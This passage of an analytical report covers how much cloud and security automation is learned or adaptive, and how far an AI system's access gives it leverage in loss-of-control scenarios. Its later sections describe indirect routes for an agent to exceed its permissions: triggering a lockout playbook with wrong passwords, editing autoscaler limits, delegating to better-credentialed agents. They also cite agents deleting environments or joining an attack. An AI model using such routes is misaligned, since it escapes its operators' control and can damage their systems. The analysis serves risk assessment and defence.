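(The rates and averages come from adding up the study's weekly figures. The study's text gives 28 change requests for the whole 17 weeks, but its tables list 49.)

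Edits per ticket fell by more than half after the edit-suggesting agent was added. The agent may still have been useful, because tickets had doubled, the engineers had less time for documentation, and some of the easiest gaps may have disappeared in the first phase. D'Antonio and Xie see an encouraging fall in resolution times, but both averages were higher in the second phase. With no control group and so much weekly variation, the study can't establish whether the agents helped. The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it.

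Human review caught mistakes. In one case, a reviewer discarded the agent's suggestion to check a log file that did not exist for that service. The agent had apparently generalized from another service's runbook. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because that feedback may lead it to recommend bad solutions.

Here the reviewer decides whether a rule changes, as long as the review is genuine. The first agent consults the runbooks for each new ticket, so one edit can affect many later incidents. D'Antonio and Xie therefore recommend treating runbooks like program code and keeping a record of every revision.

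### Agents that write their own guardrails

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a framework in which new rules can take effect without review. It deals with harm that agents themselves cause, such as exposing a confidential file. Each incident rule names the tool that triggers a check, describes in plain language what counts as an incident, and lists the steps for containing it.

In one example, an agent preparing a report copies a file of system accounts into an unprotected folder. A rule triggers a check whenever the agent runs Python code. During the check, a language model inspects the folder, identifies the incident, deletes the copy and looks for others. It then writes a second kind of rule, called a guardrail, which blocks future plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

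The researchers tested AIR on benchmark tasks with three kinds of agent, all using GPT-5. With human-written incident rules, AIR had success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. The researchers then had GPT-5 write the incident rules, based on three human-written examples and a selection of risky tasks, and used its rules without correction.

| Agent | Incidents detected | Damage repaired | Repeats prevented |
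|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 84.6% | Not reported | 91.0% |
| Controls a simulated household robot | 96.0% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Uses a web browser | 88.6% | 84.6% | 89.7% |

(Many of the code agent's incidents, such as deleted files, could not be reversed.)

The model's rules were nearly as good as people's, but some were too narrow, such as a rule about metal forks in microwaves that didn't cover other dangerous objects. Others required impossible repairs, such as restoring a file that no longer existed.

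In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran 100 tasks three times with the code agent and let AIR add or refine guardrails after each incident. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0 with only nine guardrails, so one guardrail evidently covered several tasks. For the household robot, incidents fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. But each round repeated the same tasks, so the results are little evidence of how well the guardrails would prevent new kinds of incident. Xiao and colleagues also don't report how many harmless plans the guardrails blocked in this experiment. A separate test of 85 safe tasks produced no false alarms, but none of those tasks were for the code agent, and 27 of the 35 browser tasks failed for unrelated reasons.

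A guardrail in AIR is less fixed than Borg's scoring formula. Its text stays the same between edits, but the language model interprets it afresh each time, and its readings of a term like "sensitive file" may differ. The outcome depends on two learned decisions, what the guardrail should say and whether a plan matches it. AIR's checks also made safe tasks take about 40% longer for the robot and browser agents.

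### Three tests for borderline cases

These mixtures strain any simple division between rules and learned decisions. Three tests offer ways to draw the line, and they give different answers.

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 treat adaptation as optional, so the legal test depends mainly on inference.

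The counterfactual test comes from AI safety research. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

The practical test is to work backward from one outcome to whoever or whatever could have changed it by choosing the action or shaping the rule behind it. Without that limit, the test would include every customer who visited a website.

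| System | Legal: an AI system? | Counterfactual: would it adapt? | Practical: what could have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes autoscaler | No | No | The engineer who set the target |
| Narya | Yes | Yes, while its bandit is learning | Earlier results, a random draw, and the engineers who listed the plans |
| AlphaEvolve's formula for Borg | Unclear | No | The models that wrote it, and the engineers who designed its score and adopted it |
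| Agent with frozen weights | Yes | Depends on what counts as its policy | The agent's own choices, and the people who set its permissions |

By all three tests, the autoscaler follows fixed rules. Its runaway loop on Sock Shop came close to carrying out the counterfactual test in practice, because adding replicas raised processor use instead of lowering it and the autoscaler kept applying the same formula.

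Narya, by contrast, uses a trained model, and its bandit changes which repair it prefers as results come in. The hand-written rules around the bandit don't exclude Narya from the legal definition, because the system doesn't decide solely by rules that people wrote. However, once an A/B test ends and engineers make the winning plan standard, that decision no longer adapts. The legal test classifies Narya as a whole, while the other two tests can classify individual decisions within it differently.

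The tests give more divergent results for the Borg formula. If evenly balanced machines began to crash more often, the formula would keep favoring them, so it fails the counterfactual test, as the autoscaler does. Under the practical test, a language model had a large part in every placement the formula decides. The legal answer is uncertain. The rule was not defined by people alone, and under the Commission's guidelines, how a system was built matters as well as how it runs. This favors calling it an AI system, but the running formula only does arithmetic. A test based on origin also has the odd consequence that the same formula would clearly fall outside the definition if a Google engineer had thought of it.

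Whether an agent with frozen weights can change its policy during an incident depends on what "policy" means. An agent might restart a service, see that this made matters worse, and try a rollback. Its policy has changed if the word means its plan for the incident, but not if it means the complete mapping from everything the agent has read to its next action. That mapping was fixed before the incident began, and only the agent's input changed.

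The case for adaptation is stronger when an agent's memory lasts between tasks. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) presents an agent with a fixed language model and an editable set of rules about a business database. The agent alters a record, looks for changes it did not make, and records the link as a rule. For example, it may find that changing an order's quantity also changes the total, and it can retire that rule if the link later disappears. During discovery, the agent passes the counterfactual test if the rules count as part of its policy. When it later answers questions, it relies on the finished rules and cannot experiment further, so it no longer adapts to changes in the database.

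The practical test avoids the argument about policies but rarely gives a single answer. In the Kiro incident, it identifies both the agent's reported choice and the permissions that Amazon blamed. It is most useful after a failure, when engineers need to know what to change. The counterfactual test is better for predicting whether a system will adjust when conditions change. The legal test determines whether a company's software falls under the Act.

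By the definitions used for the other systems, the formula for Borg is learned but not adaptive. It came from a search whose results software scored against recorded data, and it changes only when someone installs a new version. An inventory of the models running in a data center would miss the formula, because only its history shows that a model wrote it.

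## How much of today's operational autonomy is adaptive

The adaptive share of operational autonomy is the fraction of unreviewed actions that adaptive systems select. None of the counts discussed here measures it directly. Wang and colleagues counted kinds of management software in one cloud, Zhao and colleagues counted research systems, and industry surveys count people or organizations. Together with the production systems described earlier, these counts suggest that fixed rules still determine most unreviewed actions and that adaptive systems select a small share, with a few large exceptions. The size of that share depends heavily on what one counts.

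### Azure's node agents

In their 2022 paper on SOL, Wang and colleagues surveyed Azure's node agents, the small management programs that run on each server alongside customers' virtual machines. They found 77 kinds of agent in six classes, and each kind has one narrow job.

| Class | Kinds | Typical job | How often it runs | Could learning help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 25 | Update the operating system, set firewall rules | Every 10 minutes to every few months | No |
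| Services | 23 | Create virtual machines, scan for malware | Every few seconds to minutes | No |
| Monitoring and logging | 18 | Record processor and network readings | Every few seconds to tens of minutes | Yes |
| Watchdogs | 7 | Look for full disks, intrusions and hardware errors | Every few seconds to minutes | Yes |
| Resource control | 2 | Limit power use, manage memory | Every few seconds | Yes |
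| Access | 2 | Let engineers reach the server | Continuously, or during an incident | No |

The three classes marked "yes" contain 27 kinds of program, or 35% of the total. A monitoring program could learn when to take more or fewer readings. A watchdog could learn to recognize a complicated fault before customers notice it, whereas existing ones check for simple conditions. A resource controller could predict what a virtual machine will need in the next second. Configuration programs mostly carry out instructions from elsewhere in Azure, so they have little to learn.

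The 35% measures the opportunity for adaptive software, not its current use. Wang and colleagues found that node agents typically relied on "static heuristics or offline analysis" and that none in production learned on the server itself. The estimate of the opportunity is also the researchers' judgment. They built three learning programs to support it, but all three control resources, and none covers monitoring or watchdogs, which account for 25 of the 27 kinds.

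The survey is good evidence that online learners were absent from Azure's servers at the time. It is weaker evidence about learned decisions in general, because "offline analysis" could include a model that engineers trained elsewhere and froze. Predictions from Resource Central were too slow for decisions that a server must make within milliseconds, but they could inform slower ones. The survey also provides little evidence about systems such as Narya, which learn from many servers at once.

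The number of kinds is also a poor guide to the number of actions. Suppose each of the two resource controllers runs every five seconds and each of the 25 configuration programs runs every ten minutes, the fastest rate in its class. Together, the controllers would run 34,560 times a day and the configuration programs 3,600 times. If only the two controllers became adaptive, they would make up 3% of the 77 kinds but a much larger share of the runs.

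The survey is four years old, and Azure has since added more machine learning to its operations. AFPD, a failure-prevention system that became operational in 2024, uses contextual bandits to choose some repairs. This changes how Azure treats failing servers but does not update the count of programs running on them.

### SOL's safeguards

SOL is a framework for building node agents that learn while they run. Because nobody can fully test their models in advance, SOL adds fixed checks around them.

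For example, SmartOverclock, one of the three test programs, learns when to run a processor above its normal speed, which helps some programs but uses more power. Every second, it reads how many instructions each virtual machine completes, updates its estimate of whether a higher speed is worthwhile, and picks one of three speeds. It follows its learned policy 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10% to keep learning.

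SOL runs the model and the part that changes the speed, called the actuator, in separate loops. Developers have to supply several safeguards:

1. A data check discards readings that are physically impossible.
2. A model check compares the results of overclocking with what normal speed would have achieved. If the model does badly over ten rounds, SOL withholds its predictions and sends a default, which is normal speed.
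3. Every prediction has an expiry time. If the actuator has received no fresh prediction for five seconds, it restores normal speed without waiting for the model.
4. A final check ignores the model and looks at whether the processor is doing useful work. If it isn't, the actuator stops overclocking.
5. A clean-up function lets an engineer stop the program and restore the server without knowing how the program works.

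Wang and colleagues tested the safeguards by causing faults on a single server.

| Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are invalid | Performance falls by 17% | No loss of performance |
| The model always picks the highest speed for a program that is waiting for its disk | Power use rises by 268% | Power use rises by 18% |
| Predictions stop for 30 seconds as a program becomes idle | Power use rises by 36% | Power use rises by 3% |

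The safeguards reduced harm but did not eliminate it. SmartMemory, which moves little-used memory off the server, had to keep at least 80% of memory accesses local. On a workload the researchers designed to be hard to learn, it met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with them.

When learning worked, it saved power. On a program that alternated between heavy work and idleness, running constantly at the highest speed performed 13% better than SmartOverclock but used twice as much power. The experiments ran on one machine, so they show that safe online learning is feasible, but not that any cloud relies on it.

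SOL also makes adaptive actions harder to count. When a safeguard takes over, a fixed default sets the processor's speed, even though the program as a whole is adaptive. If SmartOverclock's model failed its check for six hours a day, a count that labeled every speed change "adaptive" would be wrong for a quarter of the day. Deoxys, Microsoft's system for choosing between a restart and redeployment, presents the same problem because it returns to an older policy when its estimate is too uncertain.

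### The audit of 22 systems

Zhao and colleagues audited how much authority researchers have given to language models in cloud operations. They searched six collections of research papers up to August 2026 and excluded claims that appeared only in marketing. They graded each system on what it did in its tests, regardless of what its designers intended. For example, one system writes playbooks for Ansible, a tool that configures servers. The playbooks could eventually run under supervision, but the tests only checked whether they worked, so the audit classified the system as a copilot.

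| Level | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, copilot | 14 | RCACopilot collects data by a preset procedure, then a language model suggests the cause |
| L2, read-only investigator | 6 | RCAgent chooses its own diagnostic tools at Alibaba Cloud |
| L3, supervised operator | 0 | None |
| L4, bounded closed loop | 2 | Nissist and STRATUS |

Twelve of the 22 systems deal with diagnosis and only four with repair. None was tested on whether it could learn from a resolved incident and handle the next one better, so any case for calling these systems adaptive depends on their ability to compose a new investigation or repair.

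Zhao and colleagues also grade the evidence for each system. The lowest grade is for tests on public or constructed data, and the next is for replays of real incidents. A higher grade is for evidence that people have used the system in a deployment or a user study, which 12 of the 22 systems have. The highest grade requires a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm. Neither of the two systems that can make changes has reached it.

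Narya was the only system with the highest grade in the literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed. It has no language model and chooses from a short list of repairs. They suggest that evidence becomes scarcer as authority increases because testing a system that acts exposes production to its mistakes. A short list of safe actions makes such a test easier to justify.

The audit covers a selection of published research, so its figure of two systems out of 22 (9%) doesn't estimate how many deployed agents can act alone. Companies can deploy agents without publishing anything, and a published system may never run outside a laboratory. Kiro, which reportedly deleted an AWS environment, is not among the 22, and general coding agents were outside the audit's scope. Security agents were also largely excluded because the audit focused on the operation of online services. The audit does show that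 there is very little public evidence on how well language-model agents perform when they change production systems by themselves.

### What security teams report

Surveys of SOCs cover deployed systems, but their results depend on how respondents understand the questions. The highest figures for agents come from Strike48, a company that sells AI agents to SOCs. Its survey for the second half of 2026, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, covered 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, all at organizations with 200 or more employees. In total, 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, and 49% used them for more than one purpose.

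Thirty percent allowed agents to act with high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within defined boundaries, and 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them first. These figures add up to 100% even though 26% of respondents had no agents, so they probably describe only teams with agents. If so, about 22% of all respondents allowed high or full autonomy (0.74 × 0.30), and another 17% allowed action within boundaries.

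The second group also fits L4 on Zhao and colleagues' scale. Without that group, 22% of the organizations had agents that could act without approval of each action; with it, 39% did.

Strike48 also reported rapid growth, from 36% with agents in May to 74% in the later survey. Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) shows that the first figure came from 100 security leaders and referred to agents "running in production for a single use case". The later question was apparently about deployment. Assuming a random sample, the sampling error for 100 respondents would be about nine percentage points either way, too small to explain a 38-point rise. A different mix of organizations or a broader understanding of "deployed" could explain part of the rise.

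Other vendors report lower figures. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* found that 40% of respondents had deployed AI in their SOC and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. This would be compatible with Strike48's figure if many of Strike48's respondents counted pilots as deployments. Darktrace, another security vendor, asked directly about autonomy and found that 14% of respondents let AI take some corrective actions independently. Another 70% required human approval, and 13% used AI only for recommendations.

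The answers also depend on who responds. According to Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, 18% of executives believed their SOC gave AI high autonomy, compared with 9% of one group of hands-on staff. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their tools are. Strike48 surveyed leaders, so its 30% may be too high for the same reason.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is a more independent source, although a security vendor sponsored its survey. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) analyzed 444 responses from people who work in security monitoring or operations and found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% had made the tools part of a defined workflow, and the other 43% used them outside one. An analyst who occasionally asks a chatbot to explain a suspicious script would belong in the 43%.

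Crowley's survey does not cover what AI may do without approval, so it can't confirm or contradict Strike48's figures on autonomy. But it suggests that much of the AI in SOCs is still used at individuals' discretion, and software used that way seldom has authority to act alone. The most common approach, reported by 38% of respondents, was to use a vendor's AI product without customizing it. These respondents may not know whether a particular alert or block came from a rule or a trained model.

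A separate SANS Institute survey on AI in security had similar results. In that survey, 27% of practitioners considered their AI deployment mature production, and most were still testing AI or using it in a supporting role. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) gives the sample as 536 people and reports that 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Their complaints included false alarms and confident but wrong answers, and both are good reasons to keep a person in charge of the final action.

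None of these surveys separates autonomy from adaptation. A frozen classifier that locks accounts by itself is autonomous AI, but it isn't adaptive. An "agent" with full autonomy may also mostly follow a script. Tim Leehealy, a co-founder of Strike48, told Infosecurity Magazine that the teams that achieve autonomy divide the work into "narrow jobs and fixed, deterministic workflow steps". If he is right, the SOCs that give agents the most authority to act may also be the ones that most restrict how agents can put together a response.

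### An invented firm's day

A firm could deploy an autonomous agent and still have an adaptive share close to zero. Suppose its software takes 110,000 actions in a day without human review. The numbers in this example are invented, including the weights, which compare the average consequence of an action with that of placing one program on a server.

| Action | Number | Learned | Adaptive | Weight | Number × weight |
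|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placements and scaling changes made by rules | 100,000 | No | No | 1 | 100,000 |
| Resource limits set by a frozen forecaster | 8,000 | Yes | No | 1 | 8,000 |
| Blocks made by a frozen detector | 1,500 | Yes | No | 20 | 30,000 |
| Playbook actions triggered by rules | 400 | No | No | 20 | 8,000 |
| Changes composed by a language-model agent | 100 | Yes | Yes | 50 | 5,000 |
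| Total | 110,000 | | | | 151,000 |

Counting every action equally, the learned share is

(8,000 + 1,500 + 100) ÷ 110,000 = 8.7%

and the adaptive share is

100 ÷ 110,000 = 0.09%

More than 99.9% of the firm's unreviewed actions are therefore not adaptive. Yet the firm could truthfully answer in Strike48's survey that it had deployed an agent and let it act with high autonomy. If every respondent were like this firm, the survey would show 100% adoption.

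An equal count treats a placement that slightly slows a program as no less important than a block that stops an employee from working. The weights correct for this. With wᵢ for the weight of each kind of action and nᵢ for its number,

weighted share = sum of wᵢnᵢ for the learned or adaptive kinds ÷ sum of wᵢnᵢ for all kinds

The learned share becomes 43,000 ÷ 151,000, or 28.5%, and most of it now comes from the detector, which took only 1.4% of the actions. The adaptive share rises about 36-fold to 5,000 ÷ 151,000, or 3.3%, although the software's behavior has not changed.

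The result depends heavily on the agent's weight, which is also the hardest to estimate. The adaptive share would be 25.5% at a weight of 500 and 50% at 1,460. A weight of 1,460 would be far too high for restarting one copy of a web server, but it could be too low for deleting the environment that runs a customer-facing service.

### Why the unit of count matters

Several other ways of counting the same day are just as defensible, and they give very different answers.

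| What is counted | Learned share | Adaptive share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and autoscaler checks that changed nothing | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| Actions | 8.7% | 0.09% |
| Actions weighted by consequence | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| Actions, with follow-on placements credited to the agent | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Kinds of decision-maker | 60% | 20% |

In the first row, a check that changes nothing counts as a decision. If the firm has 200 services and each autoscaler checks its metric every 15 seconds, there are 1,152,000 checks a day. Suppose 1,100,000 of them leave the number of copies unchanged. Adding these to the total divides both shares by 11. Having the autoscalers check every five seconds would reduce the shares further without changing what any system can do.

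The last row uses the method of Wang and colleagues, which counts each kind of software once. Three of the firm's five kinds are learned and one is adaptive. The agent counts for as much as the rules that made 100,000 changes, so the adaptive share is over 2,000 times the share in the first row.

The fourth row depends on how a chain of actions is attributed. Suppose each of the agent's 100 changes rolls back a release, and each rollback makes Kubernetes replace 40 copies of a program. The scheduler then places 4,000 copies by its usual rules. Those placements are rule-based if they are classified by what selected each server. But none of them would have happened without the agent's decisions, so a person investigating an outage might attribute all 4,000 to the agent, which would raise the adaptive share from 0.09% to 3.7%. A single adaptive decision can trigger many rule-based actions, which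 will then make up most of the entries in an action log.

The results also depend on how one classifies each system, and the tests for borderline cases do not always settle this. If the firm replaced its frozen forecaster with a learning recommender like Autopilot's, the 8,000 resource limits would become adaptive, though each would still be only a number for one program. The adaptive share of actions would rise from 0.09% to 7.4%, and the weighted share from 3.3% to 8.6%.

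One narrow online learner that runs across a whole fleet can make more decisions than all of a company's language-model agents. The invented firm is therefore a poor guide to Google, where jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of resource usage in 2020, although that figure includes jobs whose limits came from a fixed formula. If the invented firm restricted its agent to a few approved restarts, its adaptive share would fall to zero.

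Weighting by consequence has its own problem, because a few rare actions can dominate the total. If one of the 100,000 rule-made changes caused an outage as harmful as a million ordinary placements, the adaptive share for that day would fall from 3.3% to 0.4%. If one of the agent's changes did the same harm, the share would rise to about 87%. AWS's DNS failure in October 2025 and the Kiro incident two months later show that both cases are plausible. A weighted share from a single quiet day could therefore be badly misleading, and even a year of records may contain too few serious failures to give a stable average.

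A firm could still measure its own shares far better than any survey can. For each unreviewed action, its software would need to record what determined the outcome, whether that decision logic had changed since people last approved it, and which earlier action triggered this one. Some of this should be easy to collect. SOL, for instance, already has to distinguish a model's prediction from a default before passing either to the actuator, so it could save that label with every change. Consequences are harder to record because they often appear later, in another service, and someone has to decide how to weigh them, such as how many failed placements are as bad as one locked account.

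## What the distinction does to estimates of an AI system's leverage

How much automation an AI system controls matters in arguments about advanced AI because a system already built into infrastructure would start a contest for control from a stronger position. Suppose a misaligned AI system, one whose objectives conflict with what people want, tried to shut down a hospital's computers. From outside, it would have to steal a password, get past the hospital's defenses and avoid detection, whereas a system that already administered the computers could skip these steps.

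The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how severe a loss of control could be: how critical the systems it interacts with are, what channels it can act through, and what permissions it has. Cloud computing platforms are among the critical systems it lists. All three depend on where a model is deployed, so the same model could be nearly harmless in one company and dangerous in another.

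### Access and dependence in arguments about advanced AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a position strong enough to let an agent achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an agent has this advantage depends on its situation, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. That situation includes existing access, so a system that already controlled more infrastructure would need less additional capability. Better defenses would increase the capability needed.

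A decisive strategic advantage is an extremely high bar. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale proposes testing any claimed route to one by asking, among other things, what materials it requires and how others could counter it. Control of one company's servers would do badly on the second question because somebody could disconnect them. However, an AI system could cause a catastrophe without a decisive advantage, for instance by destroying infrastructure that it also needed.

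*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and raised this to over 10% in 2022. One factor in whether a misaligned system would succeed in gaining power is how much infrastructure runs automatically. Workers can refuse a strange order or report it, and Carlsmith thinks automated factories, vehicles and electrical grids would be much easier for the system to control than ones that need human labor.

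Carlsmith also explains why limiting access helps, using the example of a contractor named Bob who mainly wants money. Carlsmith pays Bob for the work but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account. This works only if Bob isn't good enough at hacking to get into the account anyway. A list of permissions is therefore a better guide to the leverage of a weak system than to that of a very capable one.

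*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if AIs never coordinate to seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. States that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. If AI replaced most human labor and judgment, other institutions could become similarly independent of the people they are supposed to serve. Competition would push them that way, because companies that kept strict human oversight would lose ground to those that gave it up.

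*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind, which it says all assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If social disruption slowed AI development, the process might stall partway.

These arguments require different measurements. Carlsmith's depends on what a system with its own objectives could reach. Kulveit and colleagues focus more on how much institutions still need people, and they suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. A Kubernetes autoscaler hardly matters to Carlsmith's argument. It matters a little more to Kulveit and colleagues' argument because it does work that operators used to do, although people still choose its targets.

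### The deflationary argument

According to one deflationary argument, counting all automation as AI overstates AI's leverage. Access matters in a contest for control because a system might use it for a purpose nobody intended, and a script has no purposes. The kubelet kills programs when memory runs short, but never to get more memory for itself. Narrow learners such as Autopilot's recommender and Narya's bandit have objectives in a limited sense, but they can choose from so few actions that they couldn't pursue a wider goal even if training had somehow given them one.

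The invented firm's unreviewed actions had a consequence-weighted total of 151,000. AI leverage would be 100% of that total if all automation counted, 28.5% if only learned decisions did, and 3.3% if only the language-model agent did. The broadest estimate is about 30 times the narrowest, although all three describe the same software on the same day.

Carlsmith distinguishes nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, from a capable power-seeking agent, which would actively resist attempts to stop it. This distinction supports the narrow count. The software behind the October 2025 AWS outage caused huge disruption, but it had no aim that engineers' repairs could frustrate.

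Security agencies also treat agents as a separate problem. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports advice from agencies in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, the agencies tell organizations to consider solutions other than agents for repetitive tasks, because those solutions may carry less risk. They also want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. For example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

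The argument is weaker for narrow learners than for scripts. Carlsmith points out that a well-coordinated set of specialized systems can act as a fairly general agent. A failure detector, a repair planner and a traffic controller may each be limited to a few actions, but software that directs all three can take many more.

An AI system can also cause harm without having aims. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), describes a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a simple malfunction. The playbook sets a high bar for loss of control, and classifies an AI system's deletion of an entire database against instructions as a "deviation", a failure that is relatively easy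 to contain. Still, if a malfunction can be enough to trigger a loss of control, a learned system's access matters whether or not it has objectives of its own.

### Automation that a model can start or edit

The strongest reply to the deflationary argument is that a model gains the reach of any fixed automation it can start or edit, even though scripts have no aims. The automation carries out whatever its triggers and configuration specify, regardless of who set them.

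An AI agent may be able to trigger an action it has no permission to take itself. Suppose an agent isn't allowed to lock accounts, but a playbook locks any account after ten failed logins. The agent can lock out an administrator by entering ten wrong passwords. The playbook's decision is rule-based, and an action log would record it that way.

Editing gives more control. An agent that can change an autoscaler's configuration doesn't need permission to stop programs. It can lower the maximum number of copies from 20 to one, and the autoscaler will stop the other 19 and keep enforcing the new limit. (Models can also influence a rule before it goes into service, as when AlphaEvolve wrote a scoring formula for Borg.)

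Human attackers appear to have used this method against the medical technology company Stryker on March 11, 2026. Such attacks usually rely on malicious software that overwrites data. But according to an unnamed source quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the attackers seem to have used Microsoft Intune, a service IT teams use to manage company devices, to send a "remote wipe" command to all connected devices. If so, they did their damage with a standard function of software the company already trusted. An AI system with the same access could have sent the same command. A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged organizations to strengthen the security of their device-management systems.

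Some agents already have this kind of access. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) summarizes a report by the networking company Cisco, which found that AI assistants in some companies can trigger automated workflows with limited human involvement. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) covers an analysis by the vendor Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. Some could pass a task to a second agent, which ran under the second agent's credentials and returned results that the first could not have obtained with its own permissions. A list of an agent's permissions can therefore understate what the agent can get done.

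Access only matters if an agent might use it in ways nobody intended. Help Net Security, citing an investigation by the research organization METR, reports that during an evaluation, OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that agents can act beyond their assigned task.

### The invented firm's leverage

Embedded leverage in the firm can be written as the share of its consequence-weighted automation that the agent could direct:

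leverage = (D + T + (1 − r) × S) ÷ total

Here D is the weight of the agent's own changes, T is the weight of the automation it can trigger, S is the weight of the automation whose settings it can edit, and r is the fraction of those edits' effect that review stops. D is 5,000, and T is 8,000, the weight of the rule-triggered playbooks. S is 108,000, because the scheduling and scaling settings cover the 100,000 placements and scaling changes made by rules and the 8,000 resource limits set by the frozen forecaster.

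| What the agent can do | Weight within reach | Share of 151,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Make its own changes | 5,000 | 3.3% |
| Also trigger the playbooks | 13,000 | 8.6% |
| Also edit scheduling and scaling settings, without review | 121,000 | 80.1% |
| The same, but review stops 90% of the effect of the edits | 23,800 | 15.8% |

The model is the same in every row, and its leverage rises from 3.3% to 80.1% because somebody gave it more access. The software that does most of the work still follows rules or a frozen forecast. The remaining 19.9% belongs to the malware detector, whose settings the agent can't edit in this example.

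These percentages are upper bounds on the agent's reach, not forecasts of what it would do. They are calculated as if whoever edits a setting controls the full consequence of every action that setting governs. Changing one of the scheduler's weights would alter some placements but leave many unchanged. An engineer might also notice the edit within minutes, and a well-behaved agent would never attempt a harmful change.

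The figures also aren't upper bounds on harm. The weights reflect what each kind of action ordinarily does, and a typical scaling change adds or removes a copy or two. An edit that shut down every service would do far more harm than the same number of ordinary changes.

Either side can be right, depending on what permissions the company gives its agent. If the agent can't trigger or edit other automation, the 3.3% estimate is reasonable. If it has unrestricted write access, that estimate is far too low. To find out which case applies, a company has to trace what each agent can start and change, including indirect routes like the failed logins. Counting the actions each agent has taken won't show which case applies.

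The estimate of the agent's leverage also depends heavily on how much of the edits' effect review is assumed to stop. If review stopped only half of it, the agent's leverage would be 44.4%, and if review stopped 99%, it would be 9.3%. These are shares of the edits' consequences, so a reviewer who rejected nine harmless edits and approved one disastrous one would have stopped almost none of the effect.

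### One model in many organizations

The calculation covers a single firm, but thousands of firms may use the same model. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent with a 1% chance per year of making a disastrous change. If the failures are independent, about ten will happen in a typical year, and more than 30 in a year would be extraordinarily rare. If all the firms use the same model and one event triggers the same mistake everywhere, then on average 99 years out of 100 will have no failures and the other will have 1,000. The long-run average is ten a year in both cases, but 1,000 firms in trouble at once would have to compete for the outside engineers and spare rental capacity that ten firms could get.

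Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against accepting the danger because of the analogy alone. They doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which the same people lose out everywhere. Their doubts don't make the 1,000-firm example less worrying, because the risk there is of infrastructure failing simultaneously.

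Buying models from several companies may provide less protection than it seems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested language-model agents in simulated financial markets. The uncorrected errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two less capable models from the same company. When the models received adversarial information, the market's tracking error was five to seven times that of a baseline with only random noise, because the models failed together. Whether the same pattern holds in cloud operations is unknown.

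Models can also inherit weaknesses through distillation, a common technique that trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that this can pass on exploitable defects, so a market with many models may still have few independent ones. An attacker who found text that hijacked the larger model might be able to use it on several of the smaller ones.

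Correlated mistakes are a particular problem when one model reviews another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. A model that tends to overlook a weakness when writing code may also miss it when testing. People also have this problem to some extent. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as capability rises, and that a model used as a judge favors models that resemble it.

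Suppose a second model reviews the agent's edits in the invented firm. Because it shares some of the agent's blind spots, it misses every edit in a group that accounts for 20% of the possible effect. It stops 90% of the effect of the remaining edits. Review then stops 72% of the total possible effect instead of 90%, and the agent's leverage rises from 15.8% to 28.6%.

A shared model could give a misaligned system an advantage, as well as lead its copies to make the same mistakes. Carlsmith suggests that copies of such a system may be able to coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of people can. But the copies would need a way to communicate across companies, and each would have only the permissions its own company had granted. A shared model also helps defenders, because its developer can correct a fault for every customer at once or withdraw the model from all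 of them.

### Override, skills and replacement

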